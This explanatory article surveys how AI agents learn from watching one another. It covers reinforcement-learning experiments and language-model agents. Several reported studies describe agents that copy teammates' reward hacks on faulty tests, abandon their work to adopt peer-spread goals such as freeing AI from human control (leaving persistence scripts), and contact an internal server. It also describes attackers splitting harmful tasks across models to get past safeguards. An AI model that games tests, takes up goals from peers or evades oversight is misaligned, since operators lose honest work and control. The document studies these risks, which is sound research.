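# Unexpected group behaviour among AI agents that learn by observing one another

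## Agents, observation and emergence: the basic concepts

Groups of AI agents sometimes behave in ways that their developers neither intended nor foresaw. This happens partly because agents can learn from one another. An agent that watches other agents work, or reads what they write, may pick up an ability or habit that no developer gave it. Research on the subject draws on machine learning, safety engineering and the study of animal behaviour, which sometimes use the same words in different senses.

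### Two robots in an aisle

A warehouse buys two delivery robots from different manufacturers, each of which trained its robot alone in an empty copy of the building. Robot A learned to reach the packing station through a narrow service aisle, and robot B learned to take a longer route. B keeps learning while it works, and its camera repeatedly shows A entering the aisle and arriving early. After some days B starts using the aisle too. Then the robots enter from opposite ends, meet in the middle and stop, each waiting for the obstacle in front to clear. Neither robot has broken down, and each would still pass its manufacturer's test.

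Both robots are *agents*, programs that observe their surroundings and choose actions in pursuit of a task or reward. A *reward* is a number that the developer's scoring rule assigns to each step. In *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024) simulated a setting much like the aisle and gave their agents −1 for every step and +50 for reaching a target. A ten-step trip through the aisle therefore earns 40, and a fourteen-step detour earns 36. Later rewards usually count for less. The discounted total, called the *return*, is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ is that for the next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1.

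An agent's *policy* is the rule, usually learned, that turns its observations into actions. *Reinforcement learning* is training that adjusts the policy over many attempts to raise the expected return. The agent learns its route through this training instead of following one the developer wrote. If the scoring rule has no term for other robots, the training gives the agent no reason to take them into account.

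Two robots in one building form a *multi-agent system*, which is a group of agents acting in a shared environment, whether or not anyone built them to work together. Altmann and colleagues point out that, for each agent, the others are part of the environment. So when robot B's policy changes, robot A is working in different conditions from those it was trained in, even though nobody has changed A.

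When *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the field, automated warehouses were among the few multi-agent systems in real use, and operators controlled them tightly. Agents are now used in more settings. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Anthropic, a leading AI company, describes agents taking on work in shared codebases and markets, and expects them to deal with each other more often in the real world soon. Many of these newer agents are language models, programs that read and write text, equipped with tools. The policy of such an agent maps text to text. The model reads its *context*, which is all the text available to it as it works, and writes the next step, such as a command or a message to another agent.

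### Trial and error, imitation and emulation

*Observational learning* means acquiring a behaviour or ability from what other agents do or from the traces and messages they leave. Biologists and many AI researchers prefer the broader term "social learning". *Social learning in humans and other animals* (Gariépy, Watson and colleagues, 2014) applies this term to any learning that other individuals influence, as opposed to learning from direct experience.

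Direct experience works by correction. The learner holds an expectation of what an action will bring, tries the action, and shifts the expectation by some fraction of the error:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (outcome − old expectation)

If B expects a return of 30 from the aisle, gets 40, and has a learning rate of 0.5, its new expectation is 35. But B must enter the aisle to learn this way, and a robot with a workable detour may never do so. Seeing A come out at the far end can give B information about the aisle that its own trials did not.

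B can learn different things from what it sees. In *imitation*, it copies the sequence of actions as well as the goal. In *emulation*, it learns only what result is achievable and works out how to reach it, typically by trial and error. The two are hard to tell apart from outside because a demonstration normally shows both the action and the result.

Tennie, Call and Tomasello (2010), in *Evidence for Emulation in Chimpanzees in Social Settings*, found a way to separate imitation from emulation. They dropped a peanut into a clear upright tube, too deep for a chimpanzee to reach. A chimpanzee could get the nut by fetching water by mouth from a drinker and spitting it into the tube until the nut floated up. Only seven of 44 chimpanzees had solved this puzzle in earlier tests, and the new experiment used animals that had never solved it. Thirteen watched another chimpanzee spit water into the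 tube, and fourteen watched a human pour the water from a bottle. Five of the first group then got the nut. So did three of the second, who cannot have imitated anything, because they had no bottle and had never seen the spitting. Both groups did significantly better than in their trials without a demonstration, and the difference between the groups was not significant. With so few animals, the comparison could have missed a real advantage from seeing the action, and Tennie and colleagues do not rule out that chimpanzees sometimes copy actions.

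The distinction matters in practice when the observer and the observed agent want different things. *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* describes this for people who watch another player choose among slot machines. Copying the player's choices works if the two have similar tastes. If their tastes are opposed, copying leads to the outcomes the observer likes least, but an observer who knows the player's preferences can infer from the choices what each machine delivers and then choose for themselves. In the warehouse, B would end up wherever A was going if it copied A's turns, but if it had learned that the aisle leads through, it could use that fact for its own deliveries.

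Engineers also use the narrower term *imitation learning* for training an agent to reproduce demonstrations that a developer has selected. According to Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, this requires someone outside the agent to pick the task, find an expert and record the expert at work. In their experiments, nobody did this for the novice agents, which instead shared a simulated world with experts. The experts had no incentive to teach, and the novices earned no reward for resembling them. Ordinary reinforcement-learning agents in this position mostly failed to benefit, so having a competent neighbour in view is not enough to produce observational learning.

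### Inferring that something is allowed

Besides learning an action's movements or result, an observer can conclude that the action is permitted. For example, B may conclude that it is allowed to use the service aisle because it sees A use it every day and never sees anyone stop A.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, varied this inference while holding the method constant. The experiments gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that only code forbidden by the instructions could pass. In one comparison, agents saw a teammate's forbidden code, which the team's record listed as accepted, and 96% of them also cheated. When the record also stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the figure fell to 68%. The visible code was the same, so the drop must come from the change in its apparent status. That 68% still cheated suggests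 that seeing a working method is itself a considerable influence.

A single message can carry all of this. In an experiment reported in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026), a scripted teammate announced that it had cheated on a broken test, explained how, and added that "everyone does it". On average, the announcement barely changed the share of agents that cheated, which was 66.2%, compared with 62.9% when the teammate stayed silent. But among the agents that cheated, the share that described cheating as normal rose from 3.4% to 13.7%.

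Agents can also learn from the consequences others face. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules? (2026)*, telling an agent that a peer company had been fined improved its compliance with a regulation, mainly in models that already responded to enforcement. Some researchers deliberately design agents to infer norms from what others do. The agents in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction (2024)* start by assuming that most others follow a common set of norms, then work out what those norms are from the compliance and violations they see. This lets a newcomer fit in quickly, but the inference can go wrong when agents have different permissions. For example, A may have a clearance for the service aisle that B lacks, and B could not tell this from watching A's movements.

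### What an artificial agent can observe

In the most literal case of observation, one agent watches another move. In experiments by Ndousse and colleagues, novices saw an expert only as a shape crossing their limited field of view. They had no access to what the expert saw or to the actions it selected, so they had to learn from how the scene changed.

Agents also leave traces in their surroundings. Gariépy and colleagues report that rats deposit scent where they have found good food, and other rats follow the trails. Software agents leave edited files, finished code and log entries. In Vaid's experiments, the trace was a file listing what each teammate had submitted in the previous round. A trace can outlast the agent that left it, and it may show a success without the failures that came before it.

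When a message describes a method, the reader doesn't have to reconstruct it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in 2026 had a shared message board. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, they became more capable by using exploits (ways of taking advantage of software flaws) that other agents had posted there. But messages can be false. The confession that Ozer and colleagues put into their team chat was a fixed text written before the experiment began.

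Finally, the outputs of one model can become training data for another. Unlike the other routes, this changes the model's weights, the numbers inside it that training sets. Vaid's agents all ran on released models with fixed weights, so whatever they took from a teammate was held in their context. A change to the weights affects every later use of the model, including by people who don't know whose outputs it was trained on. Hammond and colleagues list such training as a possible source of instability among interacting systems, but note early evidence that the worry may be overblown.

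### Emergent and unexpected behaviour

The blocked aisle is an example of *emergent behaviour*, which is group behaviour that arises from interaction and that no member shows alone. Hammond and colleagues distinguish it from mere accumulation. Dropped parcels, for example, accumulate. If each of ten robots carries a hundred parcels and drops one in every hundred, the warehouse can expect about ten on the floor, and testing a single robot would be enough to predict this. A jam happens when robots meet head-on, so a robot tested alone never jams, and its test can't predict how often ten robots will.

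Altmann and colleagues produced almost the same jam. They trained two agents independently, as different vendors might, and put them in adjoining rooms connected by a single doorway. Each agent had to reach a target in the other's room. They started equally far from the door, took the shortest path, arrived at the same moment and blocked each other until the run ended after 30 steps. These agents had not learned from one another, so emergence does not require observational learning. In the warehouse, observation played its part earlier, by leading B into the aisle.

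Philosophers sometimes reserve the word "emergence" for properties that nobody could predict from the parts or reduce to them. The informal definition is broader and includes the jam, even though a competent engineer might well predict it. The formal version that Altmann and colleagues propose compares whether the group meets its specification (what it is supposed to do) with whether each member meets its own. Emergence is not always a fault. A termite colony, for example, can build a mound that no single termite could. *Multi-Agent Systems (2026)*, a survey of groups of language-model agents, uses the term for new abilities that no single agent has, and cites teams of specialised agents that spontaneously began to help one another.

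*Unexpected behaviour* is behaviour that a system's designers neither intended nor foresaw, so unlike emergence, it is defined by reference to people. Emergent behaviour can be planned, as when designers build a swarm of simple robots to put up a structure without central control. A lone agent can also behave unexpectedly, for example by *reward hacking*, which means obtaining a high score in a way that does not accomplish the intended task.

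Some surprise is to be expected from machine learning, because developers use it largely where they cannot fully specify the desired behaviour, and they hope it will find solutions they had not thought of. In a mixed system, it may also be unclear whose expectations count. The two manufacturers each designed a robot, the warehouse operator put the robots together, and perhaps nobody designed the traffic. A logistics planner would have recognised a narrow two-way aisle as a known hazard.

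Unexpected behaviour is *intentional* if an agent, or an outsider acting through agents, chose it for its effect, and *accidental* otherwise. The jam as first described was accidental, since each robot was only trying to get through. It would have been intentional if A's score had depended on beating B's delivery times and A had learned to stop in the aisle because stopping delayed B. A camera above the shelves would record the same two stationary robots in either case.

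Researchers have already tested a case like the outsider's. Hammond and colleagues describe work by Jones and colleagues (2024) showing how an attacker could split a malicious job between two language models, sending the difficult but innocent-looking parts to a capable model with strict safeguards and the openly harmful parts to a weaker model with few. When the task was to write code with security holes, either model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, while the pair succeeded 43% of the time. Neither model needed any aim beyond its own part of the job. The attacker chose the effect, which is enough to make it intentional, although it is seldom so easy to establish who chose what outside a laboratory.

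## How a reinforcement-learning agent acquires a skill by watching another

Ndousse and colleagues designed a world to make copying worthwhile, but ordinary reinforcement-learning agents in it gained little from expert neighbours. They failed because training changes a policy in response to rewards, and an agent earns no reward for seeing another succeed. Researchers have found several ways round this, though each works only under certain conditions.

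### Why a demonstration can have no effect

Ndousse and colleagues illustrate the problem with a puzzle in which an agent must pick up a key, use it to pass through a door, and reach a goal on the other side. The agent earns a reward only at the goal. Keys never run out and the door closes behind each agent, so an expert that solves the puzzle leaves it just as hard for everyone else. The expert can help only by showing the novice an open door, which the novice would hardly ever produce by moving at random.

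Suppose the novice trains with a *policy-gradient* method. Its policy π contains adjustable numbers, the parameters θ. After each attempt, or *episode*, the method shifts them in the direction that should raise the expected return J:

∇J(θ) = Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) × Rₜ

The sum runs over the steps of the episode. At step t the novice observes sₜ and takes action aₜ, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability its policy gave that action. Shifting the parameters in the direction ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) makes the same action more likely next time. Rₜ, the discounted reward the novice collects after step t, determines how far to shift them.

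If the expert opens the door in full view at step 12 but the episode ends before the novice reaches the goal, the novice earns no reward and every Rₜ is zero. The sum is then zero, so the parameters don't change. The result would be the same if the novice had never seen the expert. Even with some reward, the formula would adjust only the probabilities of the novice's own actions, because the expert's actions enter it only as part of the scene sₜ.

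*Q-learning*, another common method, fares little better. Here the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it can expect from taking action a in state s, and after each step it moves that estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, and the maximum is its estimate for the best action available there. This is the correction rule described earlier for robot B, with the value of the next state standing in for rewards still to come.

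The estimates start as small random numbers. At first they carry some information, because each update pulls the value of a state towards the value of the state that followed it, which links the two in the network. But without rewards the estimates shrink. If they all began at 0.1 and γ were 0.9, each full round of updates would cut them by a tenth, and after fifty rounds they would be about 0.0005. When the expert then opens the door, the target for the new state is 0 + γ × 0 = 0. A network can match that target by outputting zero for every state, even if it hasn't learned that doors can open. A reward would produce a nonzero target, but the novice has to get through the door to earn one.

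### When the expert knows something the learner cannot see

Agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning sometimes make use of an expert. In *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, Borsa, Munos and colleagues (2017) trained a learner to find a goal that could be in any of eight corners of a two-room layout. A teacher in the same rooms always knew the right corner and went straight there. The learner earned a reward only for reaching the goal, not for following the teacher. When the learner could not see the goal, it did better with the teacher present than alone. According to Ndousse and colleagues, this advantage appeared only when the teacher had information hidden from the learner.

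Unlike the novice at the locked door, this learner will find the goal now and then as it tours the eight corners, and be rewarded. It is rewarded more often after going the same way as the teacher, and reinforcement learning can pick up that correlation like any other.

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), a preprint by a DeepMind team, gives a short proof of why hidden information matters. (The preprint uses "cultural transmission" to mean acquiring information from others in real time and being able to recall it.) The proof assumes that the learner sees everything relevant to its reward, that the expert's behaviour does not affect this reward, and that the learner stores a separate value for every possible state. The state then already contains everything that determines the reward, so knowing what the expert is doing cannot improve any of the stored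 values, and reinforcement learning gives the learner no reason to copy. The proof does not apply to most realistic agents, because they see only part of their surroundings and use neural networks, which treat similar states alike.

### Learning to predict what comes next

The remedy that Ndousse and colleagues propose leaves the rewards alone and gives the network a second thing to learn. The first layers of the novice's network turn the image it receives into an internal representation, from which further layers compute the policy. Ndousse and colleagues attached another set of layers to the same representation. These take in the novice's current action and output a guess, ŝₜ₊₁, at the next image. One step later the real image arrives, and the training penalises the difference:

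prediction loss = (1/T) Σₜ |sₜ₊₁ − ŝₜ₊₁|

Training minimises this loss together with the usual reinforcement-learning objective. Both sets of layers draw on the same representation, so a wrong prediction also changes the representation that the policy uses.

A novice that has only ever seen the locked door closed will predict that it stays closed. When the expert opens it, the prediction is wrong, so the loss is above zero and the parameters change, even though the reward is still zero. To predict better, the network has to represent the circumstances in which doors open, including what the other figure in the image is about to do, although that figure isn't labelled as an agent.

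Whether the novice follows the expert still depends on the novice's own rewards, because the added loss does not reward it for copying the expert's movements. A network could predict the expert perfectly while its policy always moved the novice in the opposite direction. If following a particular agent brings little reward, the novice can learn to stop. The added loss therefore allows emulation as well as imitation, as defined earlier.

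In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (2011), an observer uses the state changes it sees a mentor cause to improve its own model of how the world responds to actions. This works even if the mentor has a different goal. Recent evidence suggests that prediction alone can also capture another agent's behaviour. The model in *COMBAT* (2026) learned to predict scenes containing several agents from data that gave the actions of only one, and it learned to generate reactive behaviour for the others without any reward signal.

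Another solution is to give the agent an internal reward that depends on what it sees happen to others. *Intrinsic Vicarious Conditioning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes this for settings where a fatal mistake ends the episode without a penalty, so an agent learning only from its own experience would have to fail many times before its policy changed.

### The Goal Cycle experiments

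Ndousse and colleagues tested the prediction loss in Goal Cycle, a simulated 13-by-13 grid with three goal tiles and some obstacles in random positions. The tiles look identical, but the agent must cycle through them in a particular order. It earns 1 point for the first tile it reaches and for each further tile in the right order, and loses 1.5 for a wrong one. An agent that keeps choosing at random between the other two tiles therefore loses 0.25 points per visit on average. It could earn back the lost points by remembering which choice was right, but until it learns to do this, it does best to take the first point and stop.

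The novices shared this world with two experts, which Ndousse and colleagues had trained by starting with a low penalty and gradually raising it. Each agent saw only the 7 by 7 block of squares around it. Agents changed colour from red towards blue as they collected rewards and turned red again after a penalty, so a novice could see which of its neighbours were doing well.

Ndousse and colleagues ran each method five times from different random starting points. Novices with only the prediction loss, or with only experts present, all ended up stopping after one tile, for a return of at most 1. With both, most runs earned higher returns than the experts and than an imitation learner that had direct access to the experts' observations and actions. A simpler added loss, for reproducing the current image instead of predicting the next one, also helped, but less.

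Some novices reached expert level and others failed to learn at all. This is good evidence that the method can work, but five runs are too few to show how often it does. The paper is also inconsistent about which added loss produced the four successful runs out of five mentioned in one caption. The experiment doesn't quite test the zero-gradient argument either, because the first tile always gives a reward. The plain novices therefore did receive a learning signal, and they learned to stop.

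The successful novices beat their experts with a strategy that the experts had not demonstrated. They waited while an expert tried the tiles and took the penalties, then joined in once the order was clear. Nobody had programmed or directly rewarded waiting, but it let the novices avoid the penalties for wrong guesses. When Ndousse and colleagues removed the penalty, the novices no longer had this incentive to wait and learned to solve the task much as the experts did. The quality of the experts also mattered. Novices that trained beside imperfect experts still outperformed solitary agents, but they surpassed the experts in only one run in five.

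The novices could also follow new experts in unfamiliar worlds, so they had learned more than a route. Ndousse and colleagues moved them, without further training, to three such worlds, each with its own experts: a Goal Cycle with four tiles, a larger grid divided into four rooms, and a maze. Four tiles allow six cycles instead of two, and the original experts scored far below zero there. The imitation learners did worse than the original experts in all three worlds. The novices that had learned to use experts easily outperformed both the imitation learners and agents trained alone. In the maze they stayed ahead even when two extra agents moved at random.

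### What remains when the expert leaves

A novice that always trains with experts can come to depend on them. Ndousse and colleagues followed one successful run and found that the agent at first explored for itself and could solve the three-tile task alone. After about 500,000 episodes, it had come to rely on the experts. Its scores with them kept rising, but its scores alone fell because it had stopped exploring when there was no expert to follow.

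From that point Ndousse and colleagues trained a copy of the agent in a mixture of 75% solitary and 25% shared episodes. The copy kept its ability to use experts and regained its ability to work alone. It eventually outperformed agents that had trained alone from the start, because none of them had discovered the right strategy. This is a single run, but it shows that an agent can learn a skill from others and then use it without them.

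A simulation by Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, helps explain the difference between a dependent follower and an independent one. Their learners had twenty episodes to find rewards in a small maze, with an expert present for the first ten. Some learners mixed their own policy with a tendency to move towards the expert:

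policy = (1 − ω) × own policy + ω × follow the expert

where ω, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of following. Half of these followers were *model-free*, meaning that they stored only how well each action had paid. The other half were *model-based*. They also kept a map of which action led where, and used it to rehearse moves between real ones.

When the expert left, the model-free followers dropped below model-free learners that had never had an expert. The model-based followers kept improving and overtook every other kind of learner that had had one. Following had led both kinds through the important parts of the maze, but the model-based followers had built a map that was still useful after the expert left. Their map also resembled the expert's more closely than a solitary learner's did, although no learner tried to infer what the expert knew or wanted.

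Other learners used a second rule, which raised the stored value of any action they saw the expert take. Their performance held steady after the expert left. But when Keßler and colleagues swapped two of the rewards as the expert left, the raised values favoured the wrong actions, and performance fell until the learners had gathered enough new experience.

### Agents that remember a demonstration

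In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues at DeepMind (2023) used a three-dimensional version of Goal Cycle with hills, obstacles, at least four goal spheres, and a new order for visiting them in every episode. From the start of training, the expert, a scripted bot, appeared and disappeared at random. To do well, the agent had to work out the order while the bot was there and remember it afterwards.

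The researchers measured this with a score for cultural transmission:

CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E

E is the expert's score. A_full is the agent's score with the expert present throughout, A_half its score when the expert leaves halfway, and A_solo its score without the expert. If the expert scores 20, an agent that follows perfectly but forgets at once scores 20, 10 and 0 in the three conditions, for a CT of 0.75. An agent that follows perfectly and remembers scores 20, 20 and 0, for a CT of 1. An agent that ignores the expert has a CT of about 0, however good or bad it is at the task.

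In the simplest version of the task, training went through four phases. The agent first learned to move about, then to follow the bot, and CT rose to 0.75. Next it began to remember the route after the bot had vanished, and CT approached 1. Finally, CT fell back towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising. The agent had learned to try visiting the spheres in different orders and keep the one that worked, so it no longer needed the bot. Agents that trained without a bot never learned to do this and instead avoided the spheres altogether.

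Bhoopchand and colleagues then removed the components of their method one at a time. The agent scored zero without any one of memory, the bot, or an added loss for estimating the bot's position. If the bot was always present, the agent learned to follow but was much worse at remembering. Complex terrain also required a curriculum that made the worlds harder as the agent improved. The loss for the bot's position gives the network more help than the prediction loss of Ndousse and colleagues, because it specifically trains the network to attend to the other player.

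To check that information passed from the expert to the agent, the researchers borrowed a test from animal research. Each task could be solved equally well by following a cycle in either direction, and the expert demonstrated one direction. Across 1,000 trials, every full cycle that the agent completed went in the demonstrated direction. The agent also kept scoring well for several 900-step trials after the expert had left, although its training episodes had each lasted only 1,800 steps. The experiments do not show whether the agent remembered the order of the spheres or just a path over the ground. The only human demonstrator was a member of the research team.

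Agents do not always need an added loss to learn from watching another. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) trained successive generations of agents with an objective that made no reference to the previous generation. Each generation started from scratch but could watch the best member of the previous one, with a probability that fell to zero during training. In one task, the agents had to learn a hidden sequence of digits, earning +1 for each correct guess and −1 for each wrong one. After one generation of learning from a predecessor, they outperformed an agent that had trained alone for the combined length of five generations. However, the agents in this task received a reward or penalty at every step, so they never faced the long period without feedback that prevents the novice at the locked door from learning.

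### An open world where watching did not help

These successes come from tasks built around hidden information that an expert can reveal. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025) tested a less favourable setting, Multi-Agent Craftax. In this simplified relative of the video game Minecraft, agents gather food and materials, make tools, fight monsters and earn a reward for each of 22 achievements. Ye and colleagues trained some new agents alongside experts they could see, and others alongside experts who were equally active but invisible to them. Both groups could use whatever the experts built, so any difference between them had to come from watching.

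| What the new agent could see | Average achievements (of 22) |
|---|---|
| Never the expert | 15.44 ± 1.28 |
| The expert throughout | 14.44 ± 1.37 |
| The expert throughout, with an added prediction loss | 15.44 ± 1.35 |
| The expert for the first 50 steps | 14.68 ± 1.31 |
| The expert for the first 50 steps, with an added prediction loss | 15.12 ± 1.29 |
| *The expert's own score* | 15.84 ± 1.78 |

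Watching the expert brought no measurable benefit. The CT score was −0.056 without the prediction loss and −0.010 with it, and neither differs from zero by more than the margin of error. But the table shows that agents that never saw the expert came within half an achievement of its score, so even an agent that copied the expert perfectly would have scored little better. The result therefore reflects this combination of task and expert more than the prediction loss in general.

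The agents also spent little time in view of one another, and a loss for predicting other agents provides no training signal when none are visible. When Ye and colleagues rewarded the agents for staying close together, they did so, but their achievements fell, probably because staying in a group left less time for exploring and collecting.

The agents did benefit from company in another way. When Ye and colleagues trained four novices together, each was more likely than a solitary agent to reach difficult achievements such as collecting coal or placing a furnace. Many of these require a crafting table, and an agent could save wood by using one that another agent had left. When agents used a table, it was their own less than 10% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random among the four agents' tables. An agent that finds a table gains new abilities without having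 to watch or understand the agent that built it, but it may lose them in a world where no other agents build tables.

Language-model agents learn from one another mainly through text, and they do not automatically benefit from doing so. In *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026), ten agents repeatedly chose among 25 options with unknown payoffs. Agents running on GPT-OSS, one of the models used, earned about half as much reward per unit of text they processed when they had access to their peers' discoveries as when they worked alone.

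The experiments suggest that an agent acquires a new ability by observation only under certain conditions. The expert it watches has to know or do something that the learner would find difficult or inefficient to discover alone, which was true of the order of the tiles in Goal Cycle but of almost nothing in Craftax. The learner also has to see the expert often enough, and its training signal has to depend on what it sees, either through an added loss or through rewards frequent enough for it to learn that following the expert increases its reward. For the ability to outlast the expert's presence, the learner also needs practice without the expert or a model of the world that it can keep using.

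### Who decides what the agent learns

A designer can arrange all of these conditions without deciding what the agent will learn. In imitation learning, the designer chooses the skill by choosing the demonstrations. A prediction loss instead covers everything the novice sees, and the novice's rewards then determine which parts are worth using. In Goal Cycle, the novices learned to let others incur the penalties for mistakes. The designers had given the novices a way to learn from experts, and the experts present in each new world determined what the novices learned.

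The same holds when a designer writes copying directly into the agent's objective. Landolfi and Dragan (2018), in *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving*, simulated a self-driving car that takes its cue from the human drivers around it. Ndousse and colleagues describe this car as copying others when it is uncertain, but its own uncertainty plays no part in the calculation. The car copies when the other drivers agree. It plans its movements to maximise

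ordinary driving reward − β Σ d(μ, ψ)/σ²

where ψ is some feature of the car's own movement, such as its speed or direction, μ is the average of that feature among nearby cars, d is the distance between the two, and σ² is the variance among the other cars. β sets the overall weight of conformity, and the sum runs over several features and groups of cars. With β at 1, a distance of 1 from the average costs 10 points if the variance is 0.1, but only 0.1 points if the variance is 10. Drivers who all do the same thing therefore exert a strong pull, and drivers who all do different things exert almost none.

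Landolfi and Dragan tested the car in four situations. It swerved around a stalled vehicle that its sensors had missed, because every car ahead had swerved at that spot. It moved over for an ambulance, although it had no rule about ambulances. When all the other cars were speeding, it exceeded the limit too. When the three cars ahead left the motorway, it took the exit with them, although its own route led straight on. The same formula produced all four manoeuvres, and it does not distinguish the two that a designer would want from the speeding and the wrong exit. The car keeps none of this behaviour once the traffic disperses, so it has not learned a skill in the way the Goal Cycle novices did, although it depends on its neighbours' behaviour just as they do.

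DeepMind's agent made a similar mistake and did retain it. When the bot demonstrated a wrong order, the agent copied it and kept visiting the spheres in that order after the bot had gone, despite incurring penalties. Bhoopchand and colleagues attribute this to training in which every expert was nearly perfect, so the agent had no chance to learn that a demonstrator can be wrong. They suggest training with a wider range of experts, including poor ones and ones with different aims.

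Results from Cook and colleagues partly support this advice. They added errors to the expert that their agents watched during training. Agents that had learned from too accurate an expert relied on it too heavily and explored too little, and later generations improved less. With too many errors, the agents never learned to use others' behaviour at all. The best level of error depended on the task, and the harder navigation task needed a more accurate expert than the digit-sequence task.

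Experience with bad demonstrators can teach an agent to reject behaviour that lowers its own score, but not unwanted behaviour that the score does not penalise. If robot B is scored only on delivery time, following A into an aisle that B has no clearance to use raises B's return, and further training will strengthen the habit.

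## How language-model agents pick up methods and goals from one another

The novices in Goal Cycle needed long training before they could make use of an expert. A language-model agent can already follow written instructions and examples, so if a peer writes down a discovery, the agent can use it at its next step. A later agent may also read the same text in a file, or a developer may train another model on it.

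| Route | Input | Process | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | A peer's message, file or log entry | The unchanged model computes its next step from a context that now includes the text | A different next action, while the text stays in the context |
| Stored records | Notes, code or instructions that an earlier agent saved | Software, or the agent itself, loads the record into a later agent's context | The same change in agents that never met the author |
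| Training | Another model's outputs, or a reward earned after following a peer | Training adjusts the weights | Different behaviour in every later use of the model |

Agents can pick up either methods or goals through these routes. Suppose robot A leaves a note that the service aisle is quicker, and robot B reads it and starts using the aisle for its own deliveries. B has acquired a *method*, a way of doing something it was already trying to do. If A instead uses the note to ask B to keep the aisle clear for it, and B starts turning other robots away while its own parcels wait, B has adopted a *goal*, because it is now working towards a result its operator never requested. Many real cases fall in between. An agent may carry out a peer's request only because it believes the request is a legitimate instruction, and would stop if it learned otherwise.

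### Reading a teammate's work

In the notation used earlier, a message m changes the probability that the agent's next step is a from π(a | c) to π(a | c, m), where c is the rest of the context. The policy π stays the same.

In experiments by Vaid, 7% of agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated when working alone on the problems with a faulty test. In teams, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code rather than pasting a teammate's.

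Two other comparisons by Vaid, like the audit comparison described earlier, help separate the effect of seeing a working method from the effect of apparent permission. Showing agents a working cheat as an anonymous snippet raised cheating from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Telling agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted, without showing them a cheat, raised it from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68. Apparent permission seems to have mattered more than the method, which many of the agents could evidently devise themselves. However, attributing the snippet to a teammate whose work had been accepted made no further difference, which fits this explanation less well.

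Vaid also trained a detector on the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to look for signs that it represented cheating as allowed. On a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant being told explicitly that cheating was allowed, agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so this result adds little to the behavioural evidence.

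These agents were already trying to get their code accepted, so they didn't need a new goal in order to cheat. But what they picked up carried over to a new problem. When agents were given a new problem and an empty record, the share that cheated again was 70% among those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those whose first record had been empty. The share was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, so most of the effect depended on having the earlier conversation in the context.

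The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. This may not hold for other Claude models or set-ups, because in an experiment by Hu and colleagues that Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' reward hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Other messages can also affect cheating. In one of Vaid's comparisons, a teammate's warning that named the faulty test and the rule cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18.

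### Messages that carry a goal

In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues tested whether agents would take up a new goal from a peer and pass it on. Six agents shared a coding project and could message one another. The researchers gave one agent a different *system prompt* (the standing instructions at the start of an agent's context) that told it to promote an ideology. This agent could only send messages. After 30 turns, a language model graded each agent's memory file from 0 to 3, and the researchers counted an agent as infected only if its file clearly advocated the ideology.

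In some runs the agents abandoned their work. A group running Claude Haiku 4.5 took up the cause of whales, wrote code for translating whale calls and planned to contact marine biologists, although they had no email. Agents running Gemini 3 Flash adopted the goal of freeing AI from human control and left scripts to keep the message in place. In one of 20 trials, an agent sent a command to the cloud provider's internal server. These runs are better evidence of goal adoption than anything in Vaid's experiments because the assigned tasks suffered.

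But Papadopoulos and colleagues found their opening prompts by having a language model rewrite a pool of candidates over several generations and keeping those that spread best. Even after this selection, the AI-supremacy prompt failed on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4. Infection also dropped sharply when the first agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to persuade the rest.

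An agent's traits can change even when no one has designed a message to change them. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) reports that ordinary agents showed more anti-social traits after playing competitive games against other agents, especially malicious ones. Repeating the system prompt often made this worse, while reinforcing the model's implicit traits reduced it. The anti-social shift is a disposition rather than a full goal, but it may affect many tasks.

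### Influence without a visible message

A message can shift an agent's answers about a subject the message never mentions. Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, used the fact that language models associate some numbers with unrelated concepts. They first put each number from 000 to 999 into a system prompt as the agent's favourite, and looked for the numbers that made the agent most likely to name a particular animal. For Qwen2.5-7B, 613 was linked to lions.

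The researchers then arranged six agents in a chain, with each agent writing to the next. The first had the number in its system prompt and an instruction to spread its love of that number. After discarding the few conversations that mentioned the animal (under 1% of the total), the researchers asked every agent for its favourite animal. With the most effective number, the first agent named the lion about 1,386 times as often as the model did before any conversation, and the sixth named it 9.4 times as often.

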